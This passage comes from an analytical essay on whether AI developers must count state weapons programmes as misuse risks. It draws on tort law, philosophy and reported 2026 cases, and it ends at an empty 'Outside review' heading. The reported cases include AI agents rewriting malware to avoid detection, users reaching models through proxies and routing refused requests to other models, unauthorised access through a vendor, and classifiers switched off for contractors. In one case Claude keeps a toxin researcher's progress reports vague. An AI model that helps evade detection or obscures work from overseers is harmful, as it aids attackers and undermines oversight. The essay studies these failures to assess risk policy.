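A weapon that a state designs with an AI model falls between these cases. The weapon is someone else's project, like a refinery, but the developer's product would do some of the design work. Anyone who cites the Diablo Canyon decision to show that developers should consider state attackers therefore relies on its reasoning more than on its present legal force. The court's points about uncertainty and secrecy remain sound because they do not depend on how far NEPA extends.

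### Intervening crimes in tort law

Tort law decides who must pay for harm after it happens. American courts often consult the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the rules. Under section 448, another person's crime normally relieves the earlier actor of liability, unless he realised or should have realised that he was creating an opportunity for such a crime and that someone might take it. According to the comments, he should expect a crime if he creates a temptation to which a recognisable percentage of people would yield, or an opportunity in a place where unusually vicious people are likely to be.

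The Third Circuit found neither situation at Oyster Creek. It also considered six factors listed in section 442 and found that five favoured the NRC. For example, nobody had ever attacked a nuclear plant from the air, and a terrorist would be far more to blame than the NRC. The remaining factor went against the NRC because an attack would have effects similar to those of a severe accident.

The judges also cited lawsuits against fertiliser manufacturers over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The manufacturers won both because the courts held that the bombers alone were responsible for turning the fertiliser into a bomb. These cases are a good precedent for AI developers, since fertiliser, like a general-purpose model, is a useful product that very few buyers turn into a weapon.

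But a fertiliser manufacturer seldom knows what happens to a bag after selling it. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position, unlike one that hosts its own model.

Under Section 449, which the Third Circuit did not discuss, a crime does not excuse negligent conduct if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that make the conduct negligent. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole a diamond bracelet. The decorator had to pay because he should have guarded against theft.

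A developer that left out safeguards against weapons work would be careless mainly because someone might use its model to make a weapon, so it could hardly offer that person's choice as an excuse. Section 449 applies only to someone who was negligent, however, so it does not make the developer liable for every misuse. For example, a decorator who locks the door properly does not have to pay when a professional gang drills through the lock. A developer that has taken every reasonable precaution could argue that a state weapons programme is like the gang.

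To make that argument, the developer has to show that its precautions were reasonable. So it has to consider state attackers before release if it wants to say afterwards that it did enough about them.

### Responsibility for enabling others

The idea that responsibility for a harm belongs to whoever freely chose to cause it has a long history in philosophy. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a version of it in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that we normally trace a harm back to a free, deliberate act intended to cause it, and no further. Suppose one man drops a lit cigarette in some bracken and, as the flames are dying, another pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. On Hart and Honoré's account, the second man caused the forest fire.

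Hart and Honoré recognised that someone can be responsible for giving another person the means or opportunity to do harm, even if he did not cause the harm in the ordinary sense. The decorator who left the door unlocked is an example. Their account therefore supports the claim that the state causes the deaths, but not the further claim that the developer may ignore those deaths.

Alan Gewirth went further in "Are There Any Absolute Rights?" (1981). He imagined terrorists who threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man tortures his mother to death. The man refuses and the terrorists carry out their threat. Gewirth held that the man is not responsible for the deaths, because the terrorists caused them knowingly and intentionally. This is plausible, and it protects people from having to do terrible things whenever someone makes a threat. But that reason for excusing the man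 does not apply to a developer, which can limit its own product to prevent misuse without doing anything terrible.

A more practical worry is that the worst people would end up deciding what everyone else may do. Chemistry teachers, mapmakers and librarians all unknowingly help some criminals, and society would lose a lot if they had to stop. This is a good reason to weigh benefits against harms instead of banning everything that someone could misuse, but weighing them requires counting the harms. The harm from an ordinary chemistry lesson is tiny and the benefit is large, so the teacher does nothing wrong by giving it.

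Bernard Williams (1973) argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. Williams thought that George could be right to refuse, even though a more enthusiastic chemist would then take the job. George's refusal is about his own contribution, although people sometimes use Williams's view to disown the acts of others. A developer whose model drafts experiments for a weapons programme also contributes something, even if a rival would supply the same help.

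The developer is much less blameworthy than a willing accomplice because it does not share the programme's aims. But Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a person can be complicit without sharing a wrongdoer's purpose, if he contributes to the wrong and knows or should know that he is doing so. How bad this is depends partly on how much the contribution matters. One party's responsibility also does not reduce another's. A getaway driver's guilt does not make the robber less guilty, and blaming a developer for carelessness would not excuse a state that used a plague as a weapon.

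One compromise is to count harm that comes through another person's choice, but give it less weight. If the developer in case A gave such harm half its normal weight, its total would fall from 17 to 8.5, below its limit of 10. But all misuse involves another person's choice, so the developer should already have allowed for that when it set its limit for misuse. Halving the deaths afterwards makes the same allowance twice. The developer could instead halve only the deaths caused by states, but then it would have to explain why a state's choice relieves it of more responsibility than a terrorist's does.

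The attacker's choice matters to blame, punishment and compensation. Those questions arise mostly after the harm, when people can compare what each party did. Before a release, the developer has to decide whether to give people access to something they might use to kill, and the expected number of deaths is the same whoever deserves the blame.

### State-linked users in Anthropic's 2026 report

A developer might accept all this but say that nobody could have foreseen misuse by a state. HSE, too, expects duty-holders to consider only reasonably foreseeable behaviour. There is now a good deal of evidence on whether such misuse is foreseeable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It was published on 10 September, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

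In one case, hackers in a Russian espionage operation used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Public reporting links the operation to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The hackers copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected.

Six other cases concerned conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for a rocket. Within hours of test-firing the rocket, the group asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. In the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz takes the group to be the Iran-backed Houthis. In China, a researcher with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences built software for choosing which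 air defences to attack first. Partway through the project, he changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

Anthropic thinks the people building a swarm of attack drones in Russia were freelancers, although they claimed to have state funding. A developer may find it hard to tell a state programme from a small private team, which makes it awkward to exclude one and include the other when counting misuse risks.

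The five biological cases are closer to the harm of greatest concern in safety cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

| Research | Claude model, where Anthropic named it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, for work at a military institute | Not named | Classifiers blocked the requests, but Claude later helped to edit material from the project |
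| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Classifiers on stronger models left the researcher with the weakest ones |
| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 | Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom toxins and a system for improving them, with state support | Not named | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
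| The redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Not named | The work went ahead largely unimpeded, and the researcher had Claude keep progress reports vague |

Anthropic explains that its classifier let most of the toxin work through by design, because its purpose was to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were trained scientists working on new compounds, so they fell outside the group it was meant to stop and received help. The classifier worked as intended, so a test of how well it stopped novices would not have revealed this risk.

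None of these biological cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos. The only misuse of either model in the report was one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers without permission. The other cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found, passed information to governments and other companies where it thought appropriate, and used the cases to improve its safeguards. Bans did not always last. The chikungunya researchers had reached Claude through a platform that hid their location and served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic and its partners took down the networks behind the platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform also sent it to more permissive models.

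### How much the cases prove

Two outside experts read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought it gave real-world support to fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

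Weber's description goes beyond the published evidence. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Such research can also lead to vaccines, and even the scientists doing it may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

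The cases also don't show how much the model helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and less of it than a stronger model would have given. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but an experienced virologist could write one without AI.

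The number of cases is weak evidence of how common such misuse is, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel examples. In a separate 30-day sweep, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with links to adversarial state institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science. That count leaves out anyone whose links it missed. Investigators also had less to examine for some customers, who used a service that did not retain their conversations.

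The most capable programmes are probably the hardest to find, because they can afford convincing front companies and can divide a project into harmless-looking requests. The absence of biological cases on Fable and Mythos is therefore only mildly reassuring. The extra safeguards may have worked, or a careful user may have escaped notice.

The report gives a developer good reason to think that people with state links will try to use its models for weapons work, so the developer can no longer set the number of attempts in the uplift formula to zero on the grounds that they were unforeseeable. The report gives far less information about the damage these people might do or how much the model would raise their chance of success. A developer could still argue that its model would add almost nothing to what such teams can already do, but that argument again relies on claim C1.

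## Withholding the model or narrowing who can use it

Some of the state-linked scientists in Anthropic's report got help because the company had built its classifier to stop novices. If users like them would raise a model's total risk above the developer's limit, and no affordable safeguard would bring it back down, the developer can withhold the model. HSE similarly requires activities with risks in the intolerable region to become safer or stop. A milder option is vetted access, in which the developer releases the model only to people and organisations it has checked.

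Both options reduce the risk from customer accounts. In case A of the invented example, the total was 17 expected deaths a year against a limit of 10. Suppose 3 of the 17 come from theft of the model's weights and 14 from people with accounts. Withholding the model leaves 3, and vetted access might leave 5, so either option would bring the total under the limit.

If theft accounted for 11 of the 17, withholding the model would not be enough, because the company would exceed the limit just by keeping the weights on its computers. It would have to improve its security or not train the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

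### What vetting can do that classifiers cannot

A classifier has to judge a request mainly by its words. A virologist in a weapons programme and one in a vaccine laboratory may type the same question, and the classifier has to let both through or block both. The same problem arises in computer security, where a bank's routine request to find flaws in its own software would be alarming if it came from anyone else.

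Vetting relies on facts from outside the conversation, such as who employs the user, what the employer does and what its contract allows. A jailbreak doesn't defeat vetting, because an attacker without an account can't send the model a prompt. Outside facts matter most when the attacker is a specialist team that needs only a few answers and could easily make each question sound innocent.

Such a team would have to get into an approved account. It could steal a password, work through a proxy (as the chikungunya researchers in Anthropic's report did) or recruit someone inside an approved organisation. An insider may be harder to catch because his employer, his identity documents and most of his requests are genuine.

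To narrow access, a developer also has to know who its users are, and developers of large consumer services often don't. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026) reports that when the US government used export controls to restrict access to Claude Fable and Mythos, Anthropic had to restrict everyone's access because it could not reliably tell which users were not US persons.

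Each approved organisation gives an attacker another possible way in. If an attacker has a chance q of getting in through any one organisation in a year, and there are N of them, then:

> Chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If each vetted organisation has a 0.5% chance of a break-in, an invented figure, the chance of at least one is 22% with 50 organisations, 63% with 200 and over 99% with 1,000. Vetting therefore works best with a short list. The calculation assumes that all the organisations are equally well protected and that break-ins are independent, whereas a capable attacker would look for the weakest. A break-in may last only hours before someone notices, but a stolen account may also be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, since developers often relax other safeguards for vetted users.

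### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, and turning a flaw into a working attack, which Mythos Preview could also do, has taken experts a lot of time.

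On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

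In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI was cautious about GPT-2 because it didn't know what the model might do. Anthropic had a specific reason to withhold Mythos Preview, since a public release would have let anyone with a credit card use it to attack almost any software.

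Anthropic gave this danger as its reason but did not say which attackers it had in mind. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote only that the same skills could "accelerate offensive exploitation" if the model were broadly available. Just Security named governments and criminal groups as likely users. Anthropic's wording excludes nobody, so its decision seems to have counted harm by any attacker. But that doesn't show that the risk from governments was decisive, because the risk from criminals with a supply of ready-made attacks would have been reason enough.

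Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. It judged that the catastrophic risk from novel biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release, although it was unsure how much the model might speed up attackers who already had expertise. The case shows that a developer can hold back a valuable product because of the risk of misuse. It is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if its only worry were a state's biological programme.

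By mid-May, at least one group had gained unauthorised access to the restricted model through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. Ben_N recalled reading that the users belonged to a private group on Discord, a chat service. If so, a state intelligence service could probably have got in the same way. Access through a vendor also shows that a developer needs to scrutinise every company that handles the model on its behalf as closely as it does its partners.

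On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. The original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

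In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically sends riskier requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when they concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model. Axios also reported that Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

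The two announcements are consistent only if Fable 5 does not give the public Mythos-level hacking ability in practice. That depends on how well the system recognises risky requests. Anthropic tested this internally and with outside red teams, and set the system to be cautious. But with Fable 5, it went back to judging requests by their content, the method that works least well against specialists. Anthropic now vets users only for the version with fewer restrictions. It kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one.

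### OpenAI's "Critical" models

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

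By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was "Critical", its highest rating for cyber risk and one that no earlier OpenAI model had received. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, initially to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. OpenAI responded to the rating by adding safeguards and restricting part of what the model could do, rather than by withholding it.

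| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No access | Fable 5, with risky requests passed to a weaker model | Paying users, with refusals, classifiers and monitoring |
| Vetted users | About 50 organisations, for cybersecurity only | Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted | Advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, then for members of a programme called Daybreak Blue |

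OpenAI also has Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. This lets OpenAI partly consider who the user is without vetting everyone, but it doesn't help against a state hacker whose account looks ordinary.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and bans would stop some of them. OpenAI says it aims to stop "malicious actors", with no exception for states, but it has published no comparable figure for attackers with a state's resources.

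In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that shows how much these restrictions have to hold back. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
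|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that its test results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test network also had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of hard challenges and none of the hardest "Elite" ones.

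For a release decision, the test is most informative about attackers who steal the model or get past its safeguards. At $168 an attempt, cost would hardly limit them. A leading state could probably break into a network like the one in the test already, so it would mostly gain speed and the ability to attack many targets at once, but a small criminal group could gain an ability it never had. Developers therefore can't assume that the strongest attackers would benefit either most or least from a model.

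### When a rival offers the same help

The main objection to withholding a model is that doing so achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Events since April 2026 give this marginal-risk argument some support.

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. On 30 April, little more than three weeks after Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview, AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. On the hardest set of separate hacking tasks, it had an average success rate of 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today.

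A rival's model is a full substitute only if an attacker can use it for the same purpose. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor users and block requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more serious problem because nobody can monitor private copies or take them back. A state may prefer a slightly weaker open model to a stronger closed one that would leave records of its work with an American company.

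In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest open model in the study, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again.

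These results don't show that an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive within 7 months. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the recent jumps in ability, and its study covered only hacking, not biology. AISI and its US counterpart also found that a later open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

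Withholding a model may therefore only delay misuse, but a delay can still prevent harm. If a release would add 12 expected deaths a year and an equally useful open model will appear in six months, waiting prevents about 6 of those deaths. In cybersecurity the benefit can last longer, because attackers who later get a similar model can't exploit the flaws that defenders fixed in the meantime. In biology, a few months might allow some progress on vaccines or detection, but people would still be vulnerable to a new virus.

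The objection succeeds if the attackers in question can already get a close substitute that nobody can withdraw. The developer still has to check this separately for each class of attacker.

The argument that withholding a model makes little difference because others will release similar ones fails if the developer is well ahead, since its own release would then create the risk. It can also fail when several developers have similar models and each assumes that the others will release. Suppose two companies have such models, and each will release only if doing so adds no more than 10 expected deaths a year. State programmes would cause 12 extra expected deaths a year if one company released its model and 13 if both did. If each company assumes the other will release, it counts only one extra death a year from its own release, so both release. If each had expected the other to withhold, neither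 would have released, because 12 deaths exceeds the limit.

| What the other company does | Deaths added by releasing | Result against a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases its model | 1 | Passes |
| Withholds its model | 12 | Fails |

Each company can release within its limits if it expects the other to release, but not if it expects the other to withhold. The models and attackers are the same in both cases, so the 13 deaths depend on what the companies expect of each other. A company that releases early, or announces that it will, also makes the other's release look safer. Neither company can fairly treat the outcome as inevitable if its own plans help produce it.

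### Anthropic's promises to delay

Anthropic argues that this is a collective action problem, because a developer that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. That argument is mainly about stopping development. Mythos Preview shows that a company can withhold a model from general sale and still use it, learn from it and build the next one. The argument therefore supports continuing to develop AI more than it supports releasing a particular model.

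Appendix A of the July 2026 version of the policy makes some promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
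| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

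The first two promises deal with much of the problem in the two-company example. A developer with a clear lead can't use its rivals as an excuse, and a developer whose rivals are all careful has to be careful too. The first promise also makes the developer consider the attackers it had excluded. For the most advanced models, Anthropic's industry recommendations call for an argument that covers users backed by leading states, so a safety case that covers only novices would not end the delay.

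But Anthropic uses "highly capable" here only for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that greatly helped a weapons programme but could not automate AI research would therefore not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic assessed that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

The standard of evidence also favours going ahead. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about competitors before it has to delay, and companies keep much of that information secret. A single careless competitor releases it from the second promise. When the situation is unclear, as it probably is most often, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

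### The costs of restricting access

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it well. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, largely because of its hacking skills, so scientists and ordinary programmers could not use its other abilities either. Fable 5 made most of those abilities available two months later, although Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes pass harmless scientific or security requests to a weaker model.

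Restricting access most directly harms cyber defenders. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the strongest tools, but Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations by June. Just Security raises concerns about schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford good defences, and about European allies with little access. Restrictions could also push organisations toward the few large technology companies that have access. OpenAI admitted that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

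Wider access would not help all of these defenders equally. By June, Anthropic thought the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. A hospital that can't install the updates it already has would gain little from a longer list of flaws. Axios reported that Mythos wrote an attack for a known Windows flaw in only 31 minutes, so delay is dangerous even after a flaw becomes public. Developers could reduce the harm from restricted access by paying for repairs to widely used software, which protects people who never use the model.

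A company that withholds a model can also keep using it internally, where outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement. Ben_N warns that a growing gap between internal and public models would give society less warning and less time to adapt. Ben_N also suggests that a developer should ask whether a model too dangerous for broad access is too dangerous for its own staff to use.

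Anthropic published a detailed system card for Mythos Preview, and outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model. But the bounty programme and misuse investigations behind its safeguards relied on Anthropic's publicly available models, so Mythos Preview got less of this testing. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic also missed its own policy's deadline for discussing the model's risks.

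Anthropic's current policy has a gap for withheld models. Its regular risk reports must cover every public model, but they must cover an internal model only if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. The reports would not have to cover a model that Anthropic withheld solely because it could help make biological weapons. That model's weights would still be worth stealing, and outsiders might not know it existed.

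## Releasing the model and disclosing the risk it leaves

A developer can also release a model and disclose which attackers its safeguards do not stop and how much risk remains. In case A of the invented example, the developer would have to publish that it expected the release to add 17 deaths a year, 12 of them through state programmes.

Publishing that figure does not itself reduce the risk, but it might help other people protect themselves and help outsiders check the developer's decision. A developer might also hope that disclosure can substitute for the consent of the people the release puts at risk.

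### Who can act on a warning

A warning protects people only if someone can act on it. If a developer reports that its model finds flaws in a widely used program, the program's maker can fix them. Far fewer people can act on a warning about biological misuse. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more strictly, and health ministries could stockpile tests, but most of the people an engineered virus would infect could do nothing with the warning.

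Suppose a warning in case A leads DNA suppliers to improve their screening, which prevents 1 of the 4 deaths from organised groups and 2 of the 12 from states. The total falls from 17 to 14, which is still over the limit of 10. If no supplier reads the warning, the total stays at 17.

A DNA supplier needs to know what to look for in an order, but a scientist or regulator checking a decision needs the developer's evidence and reasoning, and some way to make the developer respond.

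### What a useful disclosure contains

At a minimum, a developer should name each class of attacker it has excluded, explain why, estimate or cap that class's share of the residual risk, and say what would make it think again. If the developer in the example could not tell whether it was in case A or case B, it might publish this:

| Item | Entry for state programmes |
|---|---|
| Excluded attackers | State weapons programmes, whether they open accounts or steal the weights |
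| Reason | Our safeguards would probably not stop them, and the model might help them |
| Share of residual risk | Between 2 and 12 expected deaths a year, out of a total of 7 to 17 |
| What would reopen the exclusion | A test in which the model gets experts past a step they could not manage alone, or evidence that a state is using it for weapons work |

Readers can tell from the stated reason whether the exclusion leaves out any risk. The range is just as useful. It includes the limit of 10, so readers can see that the release is acceptable only if the true figure is towards the lower end. The word "low" would have hidden this. A developer with no good estimate could publish a well-supported upper bound instead.

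### What Anthropic's risk reports count

Anthropic comes closer to this than its policy requires. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still listed as current on 2 December 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that weighs the remaining risks against the benefits. It may redact material for legal, commercial, privacy or public safety reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

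The policy does not require a list of excluded attackers, so readers have to assemble one from the chapters on chemical and biological weapons. This table draws mainly on Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which focused on Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers counted | Individuals and groups with limited resources | Moderately well-resourced weapons programmes and expert-backed teams |
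| Attackers left out | Well-resourced groups | Individuals and small groups, until models are capable enough to help them |
| Protections | Classifiers, bounties for jailbreaks, vetting, security for the weights | Monitoring of what the model can do |
| Rating in February | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The chapter on novel weapons clearly covers states, since Anthropic cites credible evidence of secret programmes that breach international agreements. Neither column includes a state that uses Claude to make a known weapon. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) keeps the distinction between known and novel weapons. Mowshowitz relays the reason, that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons, but doesn't accept it because making the work much easier still matters, as it does in the uplift formula.

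Anthropic judged in February that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced attackers uplift on novel weapons. It said in the same month that it could not confidently rule out the model helping moderately resourced state programmes. The two statements are consistent only if the judgement was a best guess. A reader who saw only the rating would have had to infer that from the words "substantial uncertainty".

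The August report contains numbers. As Mowshowitz reports them, Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor attempts a novel weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives:

> Lowest chance per actor = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000 per decade
>
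> Highest chance per actor = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500 per decade

Mowshowitz asks how many actors Anthropic had in mind. He quotes an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which follows from these figures if there are ten actors. He thinks even the top of the range is too low.

That top figure is about 0.2% a year. The February report cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19, so at that probability an equally deadly weapon would mean 14,000 to 26,000 expected deaths a year. A risk that Anthropic calls low can therefore mean a very large number of expected deaths. But the figures cover the danger as a whole, and deciding whether to release Claude requires knowing how much of that danger it adds, which the figures don't show.

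Some exclusions have a clear reason. Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the February analysis because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does, and it was working on nuclear risks with the Department of Energy. The reports have no chapter on hacking, which Mowshowitz finds odd. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's misuse report used Claude for hacking.

The reasoning is weakest on theft. In February, Anthropic wrote that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". It considered whether a thief might make the model widely available and thought this unlikely, partly because theft is so difficult. But the thief could be a state, and Anthropic's claim about difficulty excluded attackers backed by states. Anthropic also expected to notice such a leak and act to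 shut it down, but it redacted a footnote to that argument, so outsiders can't tell what it would do about copies on other people's computers.

Anthropic also listed changes it watches for, such as a rise in the number of potential attackers or evidence that they need less time with the model than it had assumed. Another is a black-market price above the $45,000 maximum that Anthropic paid for a jailbreak that works across many dangerous questions. This change is specific enough for outsiders to use, and it would suggest that the bounty was too small to attract such jailbreaks.

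### The human-feedback gap

The February report also described the users whom Anthropic allowed to work without its blocking classifiers. One life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, people with US security clearances could use a government version, and a few hundred others had exemptions. Anthropic left about 50,000 contractors out of this description because, as it later admitted, it had not considered its human-feedback platforms, where people talk with models or rate their answers, as a source of risk.

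According to The Next Web, a flag intended for internal use switched off both the classifiers and the logging on this traffic for eleven months, during which the contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1" attackers, its label for those seeking known weapons, and that such a person could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer.

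A perfect list of excluded attackers would not have revealed this. The gap was open to novices, whom Anthropic's safety argument claimed to stop.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

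This is reasonable evidence that nobody openly used the gap for weapons work. It is weaker evidence against misuse by someone who joined as a red-teamer, the route Anthropic thought would have worked. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job, and staff read only 30 of the 378 conversations in that group.

Anthropic published this in August, four months after it closed the gap, when the information was of little use to attackers. It did so partly to let other developers look for the same mistake. Publishing also let outsiders check an earlier decision. Anthropic had rated the risk its models posed in February as very low, and now rates it as low. It added that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us", so readers should treat its current ratings with caution too.

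The August report disclosed a second failure on the same platforms, which Anthropic learned of from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to other models, and for about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers.

### Outside review

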